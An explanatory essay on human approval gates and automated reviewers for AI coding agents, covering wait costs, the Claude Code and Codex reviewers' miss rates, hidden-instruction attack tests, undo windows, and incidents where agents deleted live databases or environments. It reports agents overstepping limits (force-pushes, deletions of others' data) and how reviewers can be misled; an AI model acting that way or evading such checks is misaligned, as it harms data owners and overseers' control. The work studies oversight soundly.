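For most gated actions, delay is only a drawback, but delaying an urgent repair can do more harm than the mistake the gate is meant to prevent. Suppose a company loses $1,000 for every minute its website is down, and an agent proposes a repair. If the repair waits 18 minutes for a reviewer and the review takes another two, the delay costs the company $20,000.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the repair is. Suppose it has a 5% chance of destroying data worth $1 million, and the approver would catch 75.8% of such mistakes. The gate then prevents an expected loss of $37,900, which is more than the delay costs. If the chance is 1%, the gate prevents an expected loss of only $7,580, and the company would do better to let the repair go ahead without approval. Approvers under pressure may catch fewer mistakes, which strengthens the case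 for acting first if the step is reversible.

In the 2018 research quoted in Team Topologies, organisations with outside approval took longer to restore service after a failure. DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency. Engineers practise the normal process every day, which gives it a practical advantage over an emergency override.

Putting urgent requests at the front of the queue is a simple way to reduce their delay. In the example with 27 requests an hour, suppose three are urgent. If the approver takes these next, their average wait falls from 18 minutes to two, while the average wait for the other 24 rises to 20. This works as long as few requests are urgent. An agent should not set its own priority, since it could mark every request urgent to finish its task sooner.

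### Ways to shorten the wait

The table compares the effects of several ways to speed up the agent with an hour of work and six gated actions. The baseline is one approver with 27 requests an hour.

| Method | Total time for the task | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 180 minutes | |
| Remove a third of all gates | 80 minutes | Any check on those actions |
| Approve each task's plan once, in a six-minute review | About 70 minutes | Judgement based on what the agent finds along the way |
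| Add a second approver to the same queue | 75 minutes | Another person's time |
| Accept at most 24 requests an hour | 120 minutes | Some of the agents' work |

Removing gates reduces delay in two ways, because the agent stops less often and each remaining request waits behind fewer others. With 18 requests an hour, the average wait is only three minutes. The obvious gates to remove are those on harmless or easily reversible actions. Before agents' permission checks were automated, the Nuro engineer built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent only sensitive ones to a person.

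**One approval for a plan.** A plan lets the approver see how the steps fit together, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. Approving the whole plan at once saves time only if reading it takes less time than reading each step separately. If the approver still spends two minutes on each of six actions, the single wait is about an hour. The approver also decides before the agent has found out which disks look unused, so deletions whose targets the plan doesn't name still need their own approval.

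Batching requests saves the approver time but makes agents wait longer. An approver who answers requests in two sessions a day instead of six interruptions would spend 20 to 30 minutes recovering concentration instead of 60 to 90. With sessions four hours apart, a request that arrives at a random time between them waits two hours on average. Batching delays a task most when each step depends on the last. If the approver checks the queue once an hour and the agent reaches its next gate ten minutes after each approval, an hour of work takes about six hours. Large batches can also lead approvers to approve by reflex again. Batching suits unrelated requests with no deadline, such as a week's clean-up of old disks.

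Requests wait less when two approvers share one queue than when each has a separate queue, because neither approver sits idle while the other has a backlog. If 54 requests arrive each hour, the average wait is 18 minutes with two equal queues and about 8.5 minutes with a shared one. But when a request goes to a whole team, everyone may leave it to someone else. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at Meta with about 12,500 developers. For changes that only a team had been asked to review, naming one person as reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%, with no sign that reviewers rushed. A gate can get both benefits by assigning each request to the next free approver by name.

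The next free approver may not know the system. Rigby and colleagues also tested a tool that steered code reviews towards less busy colleagues, but review times did not change. Developers accepted the suggested reviewer if that person had reasonable expertise and otherwise looked for someone more experienced. A similar tool at Microsoft shortened reviews by 14% to 21%, depending on the project. A rota for agents' requests therefore works best among people with the same knowledge, such as a group of duty engineers, and won't help much if only one person in a finance team understands the technical requests.

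An agent that can do something else while it waits loses less time, even though each request takes as long as before. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. But more sessions produce more requests, and a change made by one can invalidate a request from another. People can also use their own waiting time. Pu and colleagues built a side chat where users could think about the next steps while the agent worked. In a test with 16 people, the chat helped them stay on their main task, but they reported a higher mental workload.

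Capping the number of requests that reach each approver keeps reviews careful. Naito argues that if requests keep growing, hiring more reviewers only postpones overload. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. His argument concerns institutions such as patent offices, where anyone may submit work. A company has more control over its load because it decides how many agents it runs.

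In the earlier example, 20 agents shared one approver and each request waited 28 minutes. If the company ran only five agents, and the time between their requests varied randomly around ten minutes, the average wait would fall to about two minutes. The five agents would complete about 21 gated actions an hour, nearly a third fewer than the 30 completed by 20 agents, but the approver would have time to read the requests.

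## When can automated review or an undo window replace a person?

An organisation can also shorten the queue by letting software, rather than a person, decide whether an action runs, or by letting the action run and keeping a way to reverse it. Both can prevent harm that a tired approver would let through, though neither is an approval gate.

### How an automated reviewer works

In March 2026 Anthropic published the design of the automated reviewer in Claude Code. Most actions skip the reviewer. The agent can read and search files without review, and can also edit those inside the project folder, where version control keeps earlier versions. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as permission to run one formatting tool, still let actions skip review, but Claude Code ignores broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands.

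A language model checks the remaining actions in up to two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter clears an action, it runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

After a block, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. In the March design, a run with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's later documentation, such a run continues without the blocked action. Repeated false alarms therefore no longer end an unattended run, but a misguided agent gets more attempts.

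The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and it left out the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. In its tests, adding both made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. But without the results, if an agent proposes to cancel a computing job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

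### What the reviewer misses

Anthropic measured the errors of the fast filter alone and of the two stages together:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most wrongful refusals but lets more harmful actions through. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then over 10,000 actions it prevents about 810 wrongful refusals and lets through about one more harmful action. This is worthwhile if the harmful action does less damage than about 780 wrongful refusals. In ordinary coding, a wrongful refusal often leads only to a retry. For a deletion that could lose $500,000, a company would do better to send whatever the fast filter flags to a person.

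The 17% is also imprecise. It corresponds to about 9 of the 52 actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample contains only overreach that people noticed, so the reviewer could perform worse on less obvious cases.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were the misjudgements of consent described earlier. A user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might respond with a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases the reviewer treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

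Anthropic's later rules define consent more strictly. The user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, and the permission normally covers one action. Organisations can also list actions that stay blocked even if a user consents. These rules set the right test, but a language model still has to apply it to ordinary conversation. The model also treats "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block, but it can lose that instruction when the software shortens the conversation, as happened with Yue's inbox. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

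Even a correct judgement about consent may not be enough, because the reviewer checks whether the user wants the deletion, not whether the user has authority over the data. By default, the reviewer blocks the deletion of a data store that the agent did not create and the user did not name, so it should stop the storage agent from deleting the finance team's disk. But the user can clear the block by replying "yes, delete volume 7F3A", even though nobody has asked finance.

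Since March, Anthropic has switched the reviewer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 by default. Claude Code now also checks for unsaved code before a command that could discard it, and gives the reviewer the result. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen it. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

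### Automatic review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer decides only on requests to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this changes who reviews those requests and gives the agent no additional permissions.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits in the project folder, commands under narrow rules | Actions already allowed inside the sandbox |
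| Reviewer receives | User's messages and tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
| User wants a blocked action | Can name the exact action | Can approve one retry, which the reviewer may block again |

Codex's reviewer can use more context. If the storage agent had looked up the disk's owner, the reviewer could see the answer, "finance". It can also look up missing facts itself. But it reads text that an attacker may have written.

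Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. All but 720 stay in the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the 720 and blocks seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of the seven and asks the user about the other three, so interruptions fall from 720 to three.

In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This suggests few wrongful refusals, but if users had approved some harmful requests by reflex, a reviewer that repeated their mistakes would also score well. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. This isn't comparable with the 83% that Claude Code's reviewer blocked, because Claude Code's cases were real. The reviewer also blocked 99.3% of hidden-instruction attacks that tried to run an attacker's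 code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the rate to 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

A reviewer at the sandbox boundary cannot stop harm that begins inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that inserts malicious code into a formatting tool installed in the project folder. When the user next saves a file, their editor may run that tool outside the sandbox. Claude Code's reviewer also generally does not check edits inside the project folder.

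Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in 72 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions, each run ten times. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automated review, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against recent Claude models without a reviewer, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without restrictions was 19.03%, so the reviewer and sandbox together probably prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these results.

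The companies also differ on defaults. Interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code normally start with automated review. In its guide to permission modes in the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI recommends starting most tasks with human approval, and users have to switch automated review on.

### Should software make the decision?

The main argument for automated review is that it is consistent. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the software blocked far more of the planted commands than the testers did, and only the testers got worse as sessions went on. Software can also review actions at night and is cheap enough to check hundreds a day.

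For many users, the realistic alternative to automated review is no review. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts lead people to remove the sandbox or write overly broad permissions. In July 2026, Codex deleted some users' home folders while trying to create a temporary one. According to 24 Kanal's *Будьте обрежені*, this happened when users had given the agent full access and turned off automatic review. OpenAI described it as a rare mistake by the model. The incident shows the danger of running an agent without checks, but it doesn't show that automatic review would have caught the command.

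One reason not to replace a person with an automated reviewer is that a reviewer built on the same family of models as the agent may share its misunderstandings. Another is that wording that deceives an automated reviewer may work for every customer who uses that reviewer, whereas people vary in what deceives them. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer, which the company doesn't present as a security guarantee.

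An automated reviewer may also lack facts that nobody has written down. Only someone in finance may know that the disk holds accounts the team needs in April. Better reasoning cannot supply that fact, though it might lead the reviewer to block the deletion until someone asks whether anyone needs the disk.

Automated review also leaves no approver to question when something goes wrong. The customers Vorwerck interviewed therefore use it selectively. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each tool call by hand when an agent is working on production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health doesn't let the automated reviewer approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

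That recommendation makes sense only if the person is likely to notice what the software missed. In the earlier example, a deletion has a 0.1% chance of causing a $500,000 loss, so the expected loss is $500. If an automated reviewer with an 83% catch rate clears the deletion, about $85 of that expected loss remains. A person whose review costs $70 would then have to catch 82% of the remaining harmful deletions to break even. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 5% of the commands that the software had allowed. At that rate, personal review is worth its cost only when the possible loss exceeds about $8 million. If the person caught 75.8% of the remaining cases, the threshold would be about $540,000. These rates come from different settings, but a company that keeps human review for its most dangerous actions also has to give the reviewers time and a good approval screen.

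Claude Code lets a company do this with "ask" rules, which send chosen commands to a person even when automated review is on. The rules match the text of a command, so Anthropic warns that a rule for `git push` would miss the same operation with an option between the two words. For production systems, a gate in the service itself is more reliable.

### Undo windows, staged changes and limits

An undo window reduces harm without anyone judging the action in advance. The service can delay an action, such as a scheduled payment, so that someone can cancel it, or it can carry out the action at once but keep what it needs to reverse it. For example, it can disconnect a deleted disk but save the data.

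| Action | What an undo window can do | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data | Restore the saved copy | Business lost while the data was missing |
| Change access rights | Restore the old settings | What someone read or copied in the meantime |
| Send a message | Cancel it before it leaves | What the recipient has already read |
| Publish confidential data | Stop it before publication | Copies that others have made |
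| Send a payment | Cancel it before the bank releases it | Money that the recipient has withdrawn and won't return |

For disclosures and payments, the delay must therefore come before the information or money leaves. Citibank noticed its mistaken payment the next day, but by then Revlon's lenders had the money.

Someone also has to notice the mistake before the undo window closes. When an agent deletes the database behind a website, customers may complain within minutes, but a disk that finance uses once a quarter can be missing for weeks before anyone notices. In the approval record described earlier, finance reported the loss 29 days after the deletion, almost four weeks after a 48-hour delay like Railway's would have expired.

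A 35-day window would have saved the accounts. If the disk costs $40 a month to keep, the window costs about $47, less than a $70 review. With an expected loss of $500, the window is worth its cost if the chance that someone notices and reverses a wrong deletion in time is more than about 9%. Records that people need once a year require a longer window. Disconnecting the disk at the start of the window gives people a better chance to notice a mistake than leaving it connected until it is deleted.

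The service should tell the data's owner about the deletion and explain how to reverse it. The agent must not be able to shorten the window, delete the notice or empty the store of deleted files. An attacker with those powers could make any deletion permanent at once.

A staged rollout applies a change to a few people or machines before the rest. Anthropic's Claude Code team combines staged rollouts with approval rules based on risk, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. Software sorts each code change into a risk tier. Low-risk changes, such as corrections to documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest need two. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, then to users in stages, and the team can switch off a faulty feature without releasing new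 software.

From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. The fall is encouraging, but the total number of reversals may still have risen. If accepted changes had exactly doubled and the share reversed had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reversals. Several controls changed at the same time, so the figures can't show how much the staged releases contributed to the fall.

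Small first stages reveal common faults, but often not rare ones. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the first 100 users will encounter it. With 5,000 users, the chance is over 99%. A fault that leaks data can also do lasting damage in the first stage.

Limits on amount or rate work even when nobody can reverse the action. A cap of $1,000 a day on an agent's payments limits the loss over a three-day weekend to $3,000, whatever the agent misunderstood. A rate limit also gives people time to react. If an agent can delete only five disks an hour and someone notices and stops it within four hours, it will delete at most 20.

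Enforcing such a limit doesn't require judging the user's intentions. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer blocked it, but a cap of ten units per command would also have stopped the first step. Limits don't help when one permitted action, such as sending a file of customer passwords, can cause a disaster.

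### Loosening approval in stages

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which approval gives way to later review as a system builds up a record. An AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician's role changes with the number of patients:

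| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

Only the first 100 patients have an approval gate. After that, a patient may start a treatment before the physician finds a mistake. The short list makes this more acceptable because it limits the harm a wrong prescription can do.

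As with the deletions discussed earlier, an error-free record leaves considerable uncertainty about the true error rate. After *n* independent cases without an error, the 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* comes from solving

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

for the error rate *p*. The bound is about 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. These figures assume that the physician would have found every error. If the physician finds only some of them, the bound has to be higher:

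| Cases with no errors found | Physician finds all errors | Finds 75.8% | Finds 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% |

The two lower catch rates come from the experiments on approval prompts and may not apply to physicians. They still show why an organisation needs to measure its own reviewers' catch rate before relying on a clean record. The early cases must also resemble the later ones, because 500 cases involving healthy young adults would reveal little about how the system treats patients with other skin diseases.

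Whether an agent's record justifies removing a gate depends on the possible loss. Suppose an agent has completed 500 deletions without an error and its true error rate is at the upper bound of 0.6%. If a mistake costs $500,000, the expected loss is $3,000 per deletion, far more than a $70 review. If a backup limits the loss to $2,000, the expected loss is $12, so a company could drop the review even if its approvers caught every mistake.

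Weekly samples may take a long time to reveal a new problem. Suppose a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and the error rate rises to 1%. Each week's sample then has an 18% chance of containing an error. On average, the physician would need five and a half weeks to find one, by which time the system would have issued about 55 wrong prescriptions. Checking unusual cases more often would help if software can identify them.

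An agent's past record is weaker evidence of its reliability after its model changes. If Nolla Health replaced its model after the 400th patient, only 100 of the first 500 patients would have been handled by the new one. An error-free record would then support an upper bound of 3% on the new model's error rate, not 0.6%. The new model may be better, but the old model's results can't establish that. Claude Code's reviewer has the same limitation, because its March error rates came from an earlier model.

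A company can test a new model on saved cases before using it. This will reveal mistakes on familiar cases but not necessarily on new ones, so the company can also restore human approval for a while after the switch. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes an Anthropic product, released in November, that can approve routine code changes under a team's written policy. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run it in an observe-only mode before requiring its approval. A team could return to that mode whenever the model changes and compare the software's decisions with those of its reviewers. Where the decisions differ, a third person should examine the case, because the human reviewer may be wrong.

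## Who is answerable when an agent's action causes harm?

An organisation that puts a named approver at a gate wants someone to answer for what the gate lets through. But the word "responsible" covers four separate questions, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all of them:

- Who caused the harm?
- Who is to blame for it?
- Who must pay?
- Who must explain what happened and put it right?

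Priya Nair's approval in the earlier record was one cause of the loss of the finance team's disk, because the disk would have survived if she had refused. She is to blame only if she could reasonably have been expected to ask finance first. If the missing accounts cost a client money, the client would normally claim against the company, not her. Helen Marsh owes her colleagues an explanation for choosing a deputy who had no knowledge of the accounts, even if nobody blames her for the choice.

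In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) base their account of responsibility on the fourth question. Someone answerable for a harm owes the people it affected reasons for the decision, and blame comes later, if at all. They may justify the decision by showing that it was right, or excuse it by admitting that it was wrong but showing that blame would be unfair. Nair would have a good excuse if company training had told deputies that sixty days without use was enough to approve a deletion.

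Baum and colleagues also argue that people can be answerable without being at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for harms that reflect their judgement, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that anyone who could have taken precautions against a type of harm had that opportunity earlier, even if they could not foresee the particular case. This is convincing for the person who designs a gate and chooses its screen, deadlines and workload, but less so for an approver who has to work within those choices. Baum and colleagues leave arrangements with several human decision-makers to later work.

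They also reject the idea that holding one person responsible leaves less responsibility for everyone else. Nair and the designer of her screen can each owe a full explanation.

### Three kinds of incident

The answers also depend on how the gate failed. In the table below, the first agent finds a stray token and deletes a disk without asking anyone, much as the PocketOS agent did. The second is the storage agent whose request Nair approved. The third detects at 2 am that a server is leaking customer data and asks to disconnect it, but the request goes to an owner who is asleep.

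| | No gate stopped the action | A person approved it | Approval came too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent's call, and the decision to leave the token within its reach | The agent's wrong inference, Nair's approval and Marsh's choice of deputy | The original leak, then the rule that sent the request to a sleeping owner |
| Blame | Anyone who knew about the open route and left it open | Nair, if a reasonable approver would have asked finance | Whoever chose to have no approver on call, but not an owner who was off duty |
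| Payment | Usually the company, which may have a claim against its supplier | Usually the company | Usually the company |
| Explanation and repair | The person who decides which actions need approval | Nair for her decision, and the gate's owner for the screen | The gate's owner |

When no gate stops an action, there is no approver to question, so people may blame whoever started the agent, sometimes fairly. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent destroyed the live site and a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later recovered with help from Amazon support. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and execute the changes. He had decided which safeguards to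 use, so he was the right person to explain why some were missing. But in a large company, the person who starts an agent may have had no say in its permissions. Mondaq's analysis of the PocketOS deletion places responsibility on the controls around the agent.

Delay is harder to assess because the harm has usually begun before the agent asks for approval. Suppose the server leaks 300 customer records a minute and the owner approves the disconnection at 7 am, five hours after the request. In those five hours, 90,000 records leak. If an on-call engineer would have approved the request within 20 minutes, 6,000 of those records would have leaked anyway, so the delay accounts for the other 84,000. The sleeping owner contributed to the delay but did nothing wrong. The person who set up the gate without a night-time approver is far more answerable for it.

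### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down after engineers used an AI agent on it. The Financial Times and Amazon give different accounts of the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that the company normally required for such changes. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that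 the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon attributes the interruption, which it calls brief, to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

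The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second one affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment, and been able to do so only because someone had misconfigured a role. A person with the same role could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but the risk may not be the same. An engineer with excessive permissions may never have a reason to delete a live environment, while an agent trying to make a quick repair may try whatever its permissions allow. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

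The phrase "user error" also doesn't settle who was to blame, because the "user" could be the engineer who ran the agent or whoever configured the role. The Decoder finds Amazon's explanation hard to reconcile with its later introduction of peer review. The two can be consistent, since a company may sensibly change its systems so that one person's mistake does less damage. But only Amazon could make a second approval mandatory, so it has to explain why its rules did not require one in December.

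### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had a separate series of failures in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that locked shoppers out of checkout. News outlets reported that the retail business would now require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

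Internal documents obtained by CNBC leave the dispute unresolved. In them, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, which could mean human approval, automated tests or slower releases. The Financial Times reported that one document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was gone before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for.

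Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An approver who accepts an agent's claim that a disk is unused is in much the same position. Amazon calls this a user error too, but adds that its own systems allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have". This description is fairer than "user error" alone because it includes both the mistake and the systems' failure to limit its effects.

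### Does a named approver become a scapegoat?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. She compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can therefore make flawed software look acceptable while shifting accountability from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

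Applied to approval gates, the argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for letting a harm through only if they could have recognised it and stopped it.
2. A rushed approver often cannot recognise it.
3. The organisation decides how many requests arrive, what the screen shows and how much time each review gets.
4. After an incident, the approver's name is the easiest one to find.
5. Blame therefore tends to fall on a person with little control, while people with more control escape it.
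6. An organisation that can shift blame in this way has less reason to repair the gate.

Philosophers widely accept something like the first premise. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual conditions for moral responsibility, that a person contributed to the outcome and that they understood the situation well enough. But ignorance is not always an excuse. Nair did not know that finance needed the disk, but she could have found out with a phone call.

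The second premise is true of only some gates. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while volunteers with a good screen and no other work refused 75.8% of harmful requests. The third premise is mostly true of employees in large organisations, but many individual users choose their own settings and switch the prompts off. The fourth is true if the log contains only the approver's name, but a fuller record also leads investigators to other people.

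The last step is the weakest, because a company that shifts blame to an employee usually still bears the loss, so it has a reason to fix the gate. It has less reason when the loss falls on outsiders who are unlikely to claim compensation, such as customers who never learn that their data leaked.

### The case for naming someone anyway

Naming an approver makes it clear who has the authority to refuse. Otherwise, a junior engineer may doubt that they are allowed to stop a director's project. Naming an approver also gives the company someone who can explain what the request looked like and why it seemed safe. Both benefits remain even if the approver did nothing wrong.

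A further argument is that people take more care when they must answer for the result. This is true only if the approver has the time and information to be careful, and a badly chosen penalty can distort decisions. With *p* again as the chance of harm, *L* as the company's loss from a harmful action and *F* as its cost from a wrongful refusal, the company gains from a refusal when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *L*

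An approver who thinks only of their own interests compares two other costs. If *f* is what a wrongful refusal costs the approver personally and *l* is what approving a harmful action costs them, they will refuse when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *f* / *l*

Suppose a fraudulent payment would cost the company $500,000 and delaying a genuine one would cost $5,000. The company should refuse a payment when the odds of fraud exceed 1 to 100. If the approver would lose $100,000 in salary over one approved fraud but suffer only $10 worth of annoyance over a wrongful refusal, they will refuse at odds above 1 to 10,000 and hold up many payments that the company would want to make. If instead the approver's manager complains about every refusal and nobody traces frauds back to the person who approved them, the approver will let through payments that the company would want to refuse.

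A company can keep the benefits of a named approver without making that person a scapegoat. It can ask the approver to explain every harmful approval but assign blame only when a careful person with the same screen and workload would have refused. It can also name an owner for the gate, who must explain the choice of screen, the number of requests and the rules for absences. For example, if Nair had 200 requests to answer that day, the gate's owner should have to explain why.

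### A drone experiment on responsibility

Faas and colleagues tested how the choices available to people affect their sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen then listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

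An AI system had supposedly greyed out the unsafe actions. Depending on their group, participants could select from all six actions, four, two or only one. The correct action was available in every video except the last, in which every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were on seven-point scales.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had less influence on the outcome and understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. One real alternative may therefore be enough to preserve a sense of responsibility, although the experiment could have missed small differences.

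The group with one action also made the best decisions, because the software had removed every wrong answer. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not significantly improve decisions. A company may therefore face a trade-off between safety and the approver's sense of responsibility, at least when software can reliably identify the right action. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that, in that case, it is unclear what the person adds.

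The paper is less clear about how participants judged the AI. According to the abstract, their ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups.

An approval gate with only "approve" and "refuse" buttons may resemble the condition with one available action, but refusing at a gate can be safe. In the experiment, rejecting every action left the drone in trouble, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. If Nair refuses a deletion, the disk is safe and the company pays for another month's storage, so she has a real choice, provided that nobody punishes her for refusing. For the leaking server, refusing lets the leak continue, so the approver needs another useful option.

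The experiment measured participants' feelings of responsibility rather than their actual responsibility. The participants were not drone operators, and no real drone could crash. An approver who feels responsible may still lack the information needed to spot a bad request.

### Laws and official guidance in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains detailed rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but they do not apply yet. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

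These requirements do not create a general duty to install approval gates. The measures need only suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so monitoring and a stop button could be enough for many systems. Article 14 does require something like a gate for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

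The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. A company that gave the job to an untrained employee who was not allowed to refuse anything would breach this rule, even if the employee was careful.

An amending regulation that came into force in July 2026 changed the dates. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A separate duty to support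 staff in learning about AI already applies, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

Many agents will fall outside the high-risk rules in the European Commission's *AI Act*, which cover uses such as sorting job applications and scoring people for credit. An agent that deletes unused disks would not usually be covered, even if a mistaken deletion ruined the company.

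For some high-risk systems, approvers may have to explain themselves to officials. If the same company provides both the model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office will usually supervise that company. Under the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the office's inspectors may ask staff for explanations and order the company to keep relevant records. National authorities supervise businesses that only use the system.

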